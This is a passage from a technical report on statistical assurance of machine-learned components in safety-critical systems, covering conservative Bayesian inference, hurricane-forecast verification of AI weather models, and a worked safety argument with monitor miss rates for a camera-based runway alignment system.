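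Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion. The immediate trigger, Littlewood and Strigini recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), was a requirement of less than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for some safety-critical systems. Their argument asks what a long failure-free run says about the future. If an assessor begins with no opinion about the failure rate, treating all values as equally plausible, and the system then runs for a time $t$ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time $s$ without failing is

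$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

A record of 46,000 landings without a failure supports, on its own, only a 50% chance that the next 46,000 will also be free of failures, though the system may be far more reliable than that.

The same formula gives a 99% chance of getting through the next 460 landings, which suggests extending use in small steps. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version of this approach for self-driving vehicles, called confidence bootstrapping. Each stage of deployment is short enough for the record so far to support it, and safe operation during that stage supports a longer one.

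### Conservative Bayesian inference

Another reply is to take into account what the assessor knew before service began. A Bayesian assessor expresses that knowledge as a probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, called the prior, and updates it as the record grows. The classical confidence limits used so far depend only on the test results.

Few assessors could justify a complete prior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) requires much less, for example "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than 10⁻³". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence in the claim.

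Suppose the claim is that the runway system fails on at most $b$ = 10⁻⁴ of landings. The assessor's prior statement is that, with probability θ, it meets a stricter design goal of $g$ = 10⁻⁵. The worst prior puts the probability θ exactly at $g$. It puts the rest just above $b$, where the claim is false but a failure-free record is still as likely as possible. After $n$ landings without a failure,

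$$\text{confidence in the claim} = \frac{\theta(1-g)^n}{\theta(1-g)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

| Prior confidence in the design goal | Failure-free landings needed for 99% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 50% | 51,000 |
| 80% | 36,000 |
| 90% | 27,000 |
| 95% | 18,000 |
| 99% | 0 |

The classical test needs 46,000 landings. An assessor who is 90% sure of the design goal needs about 40% fewer, and one who is only 50% sure needs slightly more than 46,000. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that the method could make testing self-driving vehicles feasible if confidence is already fairly high. The most demanding targets would still be infeasible to test. For a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, an assessor who is 90% sure of 10⁻¹⁰ would need about 2.7 billion failure-free hours.

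The prior statement must also concern a failure rate at least as low as the one claimed. If the assessor is 80% sure that the failure rate is at most 10⁻³, and the claim is that it is at most 10⁻⁴, the worst prior puts the entire 80% between the two figures, and confidence in the claim stays at zero however long the system runs. Tests and experience with similar earlier systems can support a prior, but the assessor must not count the same data again as part of the operating record.

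*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that AI systems do fail in operation, so the method has to allow for failures. This requires the assessor to state the lowest failure probability the system could have. Otherwise the worst prior puts θ, the assessor's prior confidence in the design goal, on a failure probability of exactly zero, which a single failure rules out. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure of the design goal and certain that the failure probability is no lower than 10⁻⁷. One failure in 27,000 landings would reduce the final confidence from 99% to about 11%. Restoring it to 99% would take about 93,000 landings in total with no second failure, whereas a classical test planned from the start to allow one failure needs about 66,000.

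These figures assume independent landings. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops that assumption and finds, surprisingly, that a record with some failures can allow confidence to approach certainty. One explanation is that a perfect record might be one long run of correlated successes, whereas isolated failures show that outcomes vary.

### Hurricane forecasts in 2025 and 2026

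Weather forecasting has the best documented operating records for learned regression models. Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts each storm's position and maximum wind up to 120 hours ahead. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2025 forecasts with the "best track", the centre's reconstruction of what each storm did. That season was the first in which the centre used AI-based models in real-time operations. The table shows the average errors of the official forecast and of the average of Google DeepMind's ensemble (a set of alternative forecasts), in nautical miles for position and knots for wind.

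| Quantity and region | Forecast | 24 hours | 72 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, Atlantic | Official | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 |
| | DeepMind | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |
| Position, eastern Pacific | Official | 27.3 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| | DeepMind | 27.5 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| Wind, Atlantic | Official | 9.3 | 14.6 | 20.4 |
| | DeepMind | 9.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
| Wind, eastern Pacific | Official | 7.9 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
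| | DeepMind | 8.6 | 12.9 | 16.7 |

DeepMind's position errors were 18% lower than the official ones at 72 hours in the Atlantic and 22% lower at 120 hours in the eastern Pacific. Its wind forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones in the Atlantic and less accurate in the eastern Pacific. The centre's forecasters used AI models as guidance, so the two sets of forecasts are not independent.

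The samples are also small. The 120-hour Atlantic figures come from 59 forecasts, many of them made six hours apart for the same storm, and the season had only 13 named storms. A different set of storms could easily have reversed the small difference at 120 hours.

In 2026 the model's position forecasts were even better. Up to 6 September, its five-day position errors were as much as 30% lower than those of the official forecasts, and its wind forecasts were about as accurate, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reported in mid-October that the model was still ahead on position. These figures are preliminary, and they provide little evidence of how the model performs on strong Atlantic hurricanes. The Atlantic had only one hurricane all season,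 according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), whereas the 2025 season had three in the highest category alone.

Operation also revealed problems that an average position error would hide. Local 10 reports that the European AI model predicted storm positions well in 2025 but predicted intensity worse than a simple forecast based on past climate. For Hurricane Lowell in 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had the lowest position errors, but the early ones changed far more from one to the next than the official forecasts did. That matters to officials deciding whether to evacuate an area, because they need to know whether a change in the forecast will last.

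The hurricane centre uses its own record to build a kind of prediction interval. Its published forecast cone consists of circles sized to contain two-thirds of the official position errors from the previous five years. For 2026, the Atlantic circle at 120 hours has a radius of 200 nautical miles. The method resembles split conformal prediction with a coverage target of 67%, so by design the storm's centre falls outside the circle about one time in three.

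### Do AI models fail on record-breaking weather?

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three leading AI models, and operational variants of two of them, with HRES, a physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The test used weather beyond anything in the AI models' main training data. They defined a record as a value more extreme than any at the same place in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 cases of record heat, counting each place and time separately.

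Most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES over all weather combined, but HRES was better on record heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast range. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their predictions had a soft cap near the most extreme training values.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, dispute this interpretation. A model trained on squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which is less extreme than many of those outcomes. HRES simulates a single future and does not average outcomes in this way.

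A small calculation supports part of their argument. Suppose temperatures vary around normal with a standard deviation of 5 °C, and a raw forecast varies by the same amount and has a correlation of 0.9 with the truth. Least-squares correction multiplies each forecast departure from normal by 0.9. This lowers the typical error over all days from 2.24 °C to 2.18 °C. On days that turn out 15 °C above normal, it raises the typical error from 2.6 °C to 3.5 °C, and the average shortfall grows in proportion to the departure from normal. Training on squared error can therefore produce the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found even without a failure to extrapolate, though their data don't rule out such a failure as well. In either case, a user who needs a single forecast for the hottest day gets a larger error.

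Wessel and colleagues compared ensemble forecasts of heat over land in 2022 from two newer AI models and the European Centre's physics-based model. Between 39% and 45% of records, depending on the forecast range, were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble. For DeepMind's WeatherNext 2, the figure was 9% to 17%. The AI models also gave more accurate probabilities that a record would occur.

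The result depends partly on which data the forecasts are checked against. Two standard reconstructions of the 2022 weather contained about 623,000 and 796,000 heat records, and only 317,000 appeared in both. The AI models did better throughout when checked against one reconstruction, but the physics-based ensemble gave better probabilities for records at some times of day when checked against the other. The AI models also did better against weather station measurements, though about half the station records were still hotter than any AI ensemble member predicted.

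Newer models have caught up with physics-based ones at forecasting the position of tropical cyclones, but not fully at forecasting their strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the DeepMind design behind WeatherNext 2, gave better position probabilities than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but still tended to underestimate peak winds. In a test on 16 cyclones, *DaYu-TC* (2026) reduced wind errors by 22% to 33% by adding a finer-resolution regional model to a global one.

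DeepMind's results look better in the hurricane centre's figures than in Chalumeau and colleagues' study, partly because the two measure different outputs. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the cyclone model also learned from historical records of nearly 5,000 storms. Chalumeau and colleagues took peak winds from general weather maps. Wessel and colleagues tested only heat, so the earlier findings on record cold and record wind still stand for the models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

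### What a monitoring record must contain

To test a claimed error limit in service, an operator needs to count both the failures and the occasions on which a failure could have happened. The hurricane centre's practice illustrates what this requires:

- **The original predictions.** When an unexpected change leads the centre to issue a special advisory, it still scores the forecast it issued first. A runway system should likewise log the model's raw estimate and version as well as the aircraft's path, because a pilot may have corrected the error.
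- **The source of the true values.** The best track is deliberately smoothed, so it can differ by 5 to 10 miles from a well-observed storm position.
- **Gaps in service.** DeepMind's forecasts were missing for the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific in 2025. The centre therefore compared models only on forecasts for which all of them were available. A runway record should also include pictures that a monitor rejected.
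- **How hard the conditions were.** The centre runs a simple statistical model as a baseline. Official Atlantic wind errors from 60 hours onwards were 41% to 50% above their five-year average in 2025, but the baseline's errors rose by 58% to 90%. The storms were harder to predict, and the forecasters' skill had not collapsed.

An operator can use such a record to expose a false claim much faster than to confirm a true one. Suppose developers claim a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁴ per landing, and a fleet makes 400 landings a day. If the claim is true, the fleet will average at most about 1.2 failures a month, and the probability of five or more in a month is below 1%. If the true failure probability is 10⁻³, that probability is 99%. An operator who repeats the check every month needs a stricter threshold, for the same reason that developers do when they reuse a test.

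True values often arrive late. The hurricane centre's report on 2025, for example, came out on 30 March 2026. If the runway operator needed 30 days to reconstruct the true offsets, the fleet would make 12,000 landings after a change in performance before the first results were available. Comparing the model's estimates with another instrument can give an earlier warning, but only of errors that the two do not share.

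Missing values can hide failures. Suppose the true offset is available for 95% of landings, and the system failed on 0.1% of those. If it failed on all of the remaining 5%, the overall failure rate would be 5.1%. The values may well be missing for a reason connected with failure, such as bad weather that also disrupted the reference equipment. One remedy is to choose some of the landings with missing offsets at random and reconstruct their offsets by hand. If 459 such landings contain no failures, the operator can say with 99% confidence that the system failed on at most 1% of the landings with missing offsets, which adds at most 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate.

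Some gaps come from the scoring rules. The hurricane centre scores a forecast only if the storm is still a tropical cyclone at the time the forecast refers to. A forecast that a storm will be a strong hurricane on day five therefore adds nothing to the average error if the storm has died out by day four.

### When an update resets the record

A retrained model is a different function, so its count of failure-free landings starts at zero. Google DeepMind put an updated model into operation in October 2025 and enlarged its ensemble from 50 members to 1,000 for 2026. The 2026 results are therefore evidence about a different system from the one that ran in 2025.

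Developers can reuse part of the evidence from the old model's record by replaying the recorded inputs through the new model. Suppose the old runway model had no error above 5 m in 46,000 landings, and the new model's estimates never differ from the old ones by more than 0.5 m on the same pictures. Each result limits the probability of exceeding its threshold to 10⁻⁴ per landing, at 99% confidence. Together they imply that the new model's probability of an error above 5.5 m is at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ per landing, with at least 98% confidence. This holds only if the developers did not use those recordings to build the new model. A replay also doesn't test how the new estimates affect steering, and it is of little use for an update that changes many outputs.

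The European Centre's correction for storm intensity shows how testing on past storms differs from forecasting new ones. Local 10 reports that in tests on the 2025 season, the correction cut the single AI forecast's intensity error by a factor of three. But that was the season in which the problem had been so obvious, and the August correction did not yet cover the ensembles that forecasters mainly use.

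*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* also describes extensions of conservative Bayesian inference that allow evidence from before a software change to be used after it, assuming the change is an improvement. For a learned model, that assumption needs to be checked in each operating condition. In the FAA study of runway alignment, training on all four light conditions instead of overcast images alone greatly improved the estimates at night but made them worse in overcast conditions.

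## Combining the evidence into a safety argument

A safety argument connects evidence to a claim about a whole system through a series of inferences, and states the assumption behind each one. For the runway model, the claim is about landings, but the evidence is about pictures, test approaches and computer hardware.

### From the landing system down to the tests

Suppose the camera system shows lateral guidance to a crew who can also see the runway, and the hazard assessment classifies wrong guidance as a major failure condition. The objective is then 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. If an average flight lasts four hours and includes one approach, wrong guidance may occur on at most 4 × 10⁻⁵ of approaches, or one in 25,000.

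A filter smooths the model's estimates. An error is persistent if the filtered estimate is wrong by more than 5 m for at least two seconds. A monitor raises an alarm when it detects a problem. The crew then ignore the guidance and, if necessary, climb away and try again. The figures are illustrative, but a real argument would need the same steps.

| Inference | Assumption it needs | Main evidence |
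|---|---|---|
| Only persistent errors can cause harm | The 5 m and two-second limits are right for every permitted speed and wind | Simulated approaches with deliberately added errors |
| No persistent error in 4,603 test approaches means at most 1 in 1,000 has one, with 99% confidence | The true offsets are accurate, and nobody used these approaches to build the model | Held-out test |
| Correlated frames do not weaken that figure | Each approach counts as one test, and the approaches are independent of each other | Approaches spread over many airports, days and seasons |
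| The figure also applies in service | The test approaches have the same mix of runways, light and weather as real traffic | Traffic and weather records |
| Approaches unlike the tests trigger the alarm | The monitor recognises conditions that the developers did not foresee | Tests just outside the operating conditions |
| The crew are safe after an alarm | They notice it in time, and can land or climb away without the camera | Simulator sessions and records of abandoned approaches |
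| The aircraft's computer gives the same estimates as the tested model | Converting the model for that computer does not change its estimates materially | Test approaches replayed on the flight computer |

Arguments often leave some assumptions unstated. Pai lists four assumptions behind his sign-detection requirements: the camera works properly, nothing else in view resembles a No Entry sign, the data arrive complete and in order, and pre-processing adds nothing misleading. If the argument for the runway model similarly assumed that no other painted line resembles the centreline, it would exclude one of the model's most likely failures. Stating the assumption lets a reviewer object to it.

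The last inference in the table needs unfamiliar evidence because the usual software checks show little about a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, give the example of structural coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. A single test can reach 100%, since every input exercises every neuron to some degree. They add that engineers have to check that the installed model matches the trained one after integration, because checking the software and hardware separately cannot confirm this.

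The simplest solution is to run the held-out test on the flight computer, so that the tested model is the installed one. If the team has already tested on another computer, it can replay the recordings on both and tighten the error limit slightly to allow for any small difference, as it would for a simplified or retrained model. Cima and colleagues warn that the development platform affects the result in ways beyond writing and compiling code, so the team would need to repeat this step after a later change of processor or software library.

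### Adding up the risk

Suppose the monitor misses 1 in 100 persistent errors. Suppose also that 1 approach in 1,000 takes place in conditions unlike the tests, where the developers cautiously assume the guidance is always wrong. The monitor misses 1 in 100 of these errors too. It raises an alarm on 2% of all approaches, and the crew fail to recover safely after 1 in 10,000 alarms.

| Route to harm | Calculation | Probability per approach |
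|---|---|---|
| Persistent error without an alarm | 10⁻³ × 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ |
| Unfamiliar conditions without an alarm | 10⁻³ × 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ |
| Alarm followed by an unsafe recovery | 0.02 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

This leaves 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ of the budget for everything else, such as a failed display or a wrong runway width in the database.

Most of the alarms are false, since persistent errors and unfamiliar conditions together affect only about 0.2% of approaches. False alarms carry some risk because abandoning an approach is not perfectly safe. If the developers made the monitor sensitive enough to raise an alarm on 20% of approaches, unsafe recoveries alone would contribute 2 × 10⁻⁵. The total would then reach the budget unless the monitor also missed fewer errors.

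### When the model and the monitor fail together

The first row of the calculation uses a conditional probability:

$$\Pr(\text{error and no alarm}) = \Pr(\text{error})\times\Pr(\text{no alarm}\mid\text{error})$$

The 1% miss rate therefore has to be estimated from approaches where this model made a persistent error. Tests on pictures without a runway, like those of the Daedalean detector, provide little evidence that the monitor would detect the model confidently following the wrong painted line, because the monitor may classify such a picture as normal.

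Suppose the monitor misses every error of one kind, such as following the wrong line, and 1% of all others. The result depends on how common that kind is:

| Share of persistent errors that the monitor always misses | Persistent errors without an alarm, per approach |
|---|---|
| None | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| All | 10⁻³ |

If the model and the monitor always fail on the same inputs, the monitor does not reduce the risk, which is then 25 times the entire budget. Even with a 10% overlap, the risk is nearly three times the budget.

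Measuring the right miss rate takes a lot of data. To show with 99% confidence that the monitor misses at most 1% of persistent errors, the developers must test it on 459 of them, and it must catch every one. If such errors occur on 1 approach in 1,000, collecting them takes about 459,000 approaches. Testing directly that the combined system has at most 10⁻⁵ undetected errors per approach would take about 460,000. Splitting the claim into two easier ones therefore saves almost no testing if the developers wait for failures to occur naturally.

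It does save testing if the developers can produce failures more quickly. An automatic search in a simulator might find 459 in a few days, but the miss rate on those failures is useful only if they resemble the ones that occur in service. If almost all of them involve glare, they provide almost no evidence about failures involving wrong lines. The developers can sort the failures by cause, measure the miss rate for each cause, and use the highest rate for causes whose frequency they don't know.

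A monitor that uses different information from the model is less likely to share its failures. Satellite navigation, for example, is unaffected by glare. But if the monitor and the camera system use the same runway database, a wrong entry could cause errors in both. The crew are not fully independent either, since haze makes the model more likely to be wrong and the crew less likely to notice.

### Adding the confidence parameters

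The calculation uses six figures: the rates of persistent errors, unfamiliar conditions and alarms, the monitor's two miss rates, and the rate of unsafe recoveries. Suppose the developers have a separate upper limit for each, with δ = 0.01. By the union bound, the probability that at least one limit fails is at most the sum of the six δs, or 6%, even if the six tests share some of their data. The total of 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ therefore holds with at least 94% confidence.

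For 99% confidence in the total, the developers can set each δ to 0.01/6. This requires about 39% more data for each limit. The error-free test grows from 4,603 approaches to about 6,400, and the monitor must catch 637 persistent errors instead of 459.

The δs should not be multiplied. Two limits with δ = 0.01 each do not give a combined δ of 0.0001, because the argument fails if either limit fails.

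The 99% also covers only bad luck in sampling, not the chance that 5 m is the wrong limit or that the test approaches differ from real traffic. The rate of unfamiliar conditions is particularly uncertain, because weather records can show how often fog occurs but not how often the aircraft will meet conditions nobody anticipated. An assessor can state a degree of belief in such assumptions, as in conservative Bayesian inference, but more test approaches of the same kind will not make them more certain.

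### Propagating a generalisation bound

Researchers disagree about which part of such an argument to rely on most. Kaindl and Kramer would rely on the generalisation bound. In their proposal, developers train a model, measure its error, compute the bound and pass it to the hazard analysis. If the bound is too high, they add data, especially difficult cases, and repeat the process.

This approach is attractive because engineers can enter a number with a stated margin into a fault tree. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 relies on careful development and includes no explicit estimate of software failure probabilities, so Kaindl and Kramer suggest that learned systems might eventually have better safety cases than conventional software. They also suggest giving a model different error probabilities in different conditions, as engineers do for hardware at different temperatures.

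Bounds proved from training data may be too loose to meet the target. If the developers could prove only that errors occur in at most 1.5% of approaches, a monitor that missed 1% of those errors would lower the bound to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, almost four times the example's budget. Using held-out approaches instead, as in the example, largely solves this problem for moderate targets.

Kaindl and Kramer also recognise that adding difficult cases can make the training data unrepresentative. A held-out bound remains valid, because it allows any mixture of training data as long as the test data represent conditions in service. But each further round of training needs new test data or a smaller δ.

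Their terminology would also need to change for a landing system. They use "failure" only for a complete loss of the component's ability to perform its function, and call a wrong answer an "error". But a landing aid that keeps running and shows the wrong offset with high confidence may be more dangerous than one that stops.

### Guaranteeing a monitored model region by region

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, doubt that a neural network can be good enough on its own, because failures are too easy to find. They propose a two-step method for analysing and testing both the learned component and the whole system, aiming to extend statistical guarantees from the component to the system. They want to guarantee the network and its monitor together as one component.

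The monitor starts from recorded decisions and the features the network computed for each. It groups similar records and draws a box around each group in feature space. In use, it accepts a decision whose features fall in a box of good decisions and rejects one whose features fall in a box of bad decisions. One statistical limit applies to the error rate within each box, and another to how reliably the monitor can tell whether a new input belongs to one of the boxes.

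Bensalem and colleagues leave the combination of these limits to future work, but a simple version can be calculated. Suppose each of 100 boxes of good decisions receives 1,000 new independent examples, with no error above τ. Dividing a total δ of 0.01 equally among the boxes gives a limit of 0.92% on the error rate in each. At most 0.92% of accepted estimates are then wrong, even if some boxes become much more common in service. Pooling all 100,000 examples would give a limit of 0.0046%, which is 200 times tighter but holds only for the mixture of boxes in the test.

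The examples must be new because the developers used the old ones to choose the boxes. But new examples do not help if an unfamiliar picture happens to produce familiar features, because the monitor then accepts the picture and the limit for that box no longer applies.

The proposal is more persuasive on failures that occur together. An average error rate is enough if perception failures are unrelated to failures elsewhere in the system. If they are related, Bensalem and colleagues recommend a guarantee about the current input instead. The runway system would then need a separate limit for approaches in haze, when the crew are also less able to catch a mistake.

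### Replacing the bound with exhaustive checks

With an exhaustive check, one step of the argument no longer depends on δ or the distribution of inputs. In the collision-avoidance study by the German Aerospace Center, even a poor network would pass, but it would need more memory for stored exceptions.

Checking much larger tables appears feasible. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* estimates that one part of a full-specification table for unmanned aircraft would have about 1.2 billion points, compared with about 54,000 in the simplified version. Checking that part would take about seven hours at the speed measured on a desktop processor. Storing the exceptions could be a bigger problem, because a more complicated table would probably produce many more of them.

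Exhaustive checking fails for the runway model because no table gives the true offset for every possible picture. Supporters of the strategy can reply that a landing system contains other learned functions that have a reference, such as a surrogate for braking distance. Checking those exhaustively would leave more of the risk budget for the runway model.

### Relying on the architecture

The worked example mostly follows a fourth strategy, in which the surrounding system is designed so that the model needs only a modest guarantee. A large test programme can support a claim of one persistent error in 1,000 approaches, whereas a model with no monitor or fallback would need to be at least 25 times better. Pai's sign detector benefits in the same way from its confirmation rule. He describes his design as a single channel, in which the failure of any element compromises the whole function. A design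 with redundant or dissimilar channels could therefore allow each part a higher failure probability.

Critics can object that this only moves the difficulty from the model to the claim that the parts fail independently. The objection is strong, given that 459,000 approaches are needed to collect natural failures. The best reply is to choose parts whose failures have different physical causes, and then test for any shared causes that remain. A team can check whether glare affects satellite navigation much more easily than whether two networks trained on the same pictures share a rare mistake.

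Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not let developers lower the assurance level merely because a learned component is part of a larger system. The system's architecture can therefore allow the model a higher error rate, but the developers must still work just as rigorously.

For a camera-based system, relying on the architecture is the most convincing of the four strategies because it is the only one whose numerical claims can feasibly be tested. It still needs a bound for the model, preferably one from held-out approaches. The region-by-region method could strengthen the monitor, and exhaustive checks suit the small numerical functions around it.

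### What the standards require

The most relevant standard for the runway example, ED-324/ARP6983, is not finished. EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, and the engineering association SAE International have worked on it together since 2019. EUROCAE had earlier planned to publish it by the end of 2025, but its working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026. Supporting material, including worked use cases, is due in June 2027.

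*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation of the standard's seventh draft, reports about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. The first issue will cover models that learn from labelled examples before release and do not learn in use. Its highest assurance level will be C, the usual level for a major failure condition, so it could apply to the runway example. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on hardware for neural networks, predicts that regulators will recognise the standard as a means of compliance.

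The presentation describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, which seems to rule out a failure probability. But the committee also describes its approach as performance-based, with thresholds and accepted errors. The two descriptions are consistent if the permitted error rate is part of the requirement, so that a model with a persistent error on at most 1 approach in 1,000 counts as correct. The presentation does not mention generalisation bounds, though the final standard may.

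According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft focuses more on the development process than on the finished product. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of a model, including its expected error and the level of confidence, and to show that the deployed system meets them. A held-out bound supplies both figures, although the FAA does not explicitly ask for one.

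The FAA has agreed a method of compliance for one small neural network, a Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company's initial submission described the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. The function is at level D, the least demanding in the earlier table, and the pilot chooses the altitude.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, supplements ISO 26262 with guidance on AI in road vehicles. It calls for an argument that the AI components are acceptably safe, but leaves developers to choose and justify their metrics and targets. UL 4600, first published in 2020 as a standard for autonomous products, also requires a safety case and sets no minimum performance level.

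| Text | Status | Position on generalisation bounds |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published guidance | Requests one by name |
| FAA expectations | Applied case by case | Accepts one as evidence of expected error and confidence |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Not mentioned in the 2025 presentation, but compatible with its performance thresholds |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published specification | Accepts one as evidence, without requiring it |
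| UL 4600 | Published standard | Silent, but a developer can include one in the safety case |

A limit on persistent errors per approach, estimated from held-out data, could therefore be useful under all five. EASA's proposed Issue 03 would be harder to satisfy because it has a separate a priori objective.
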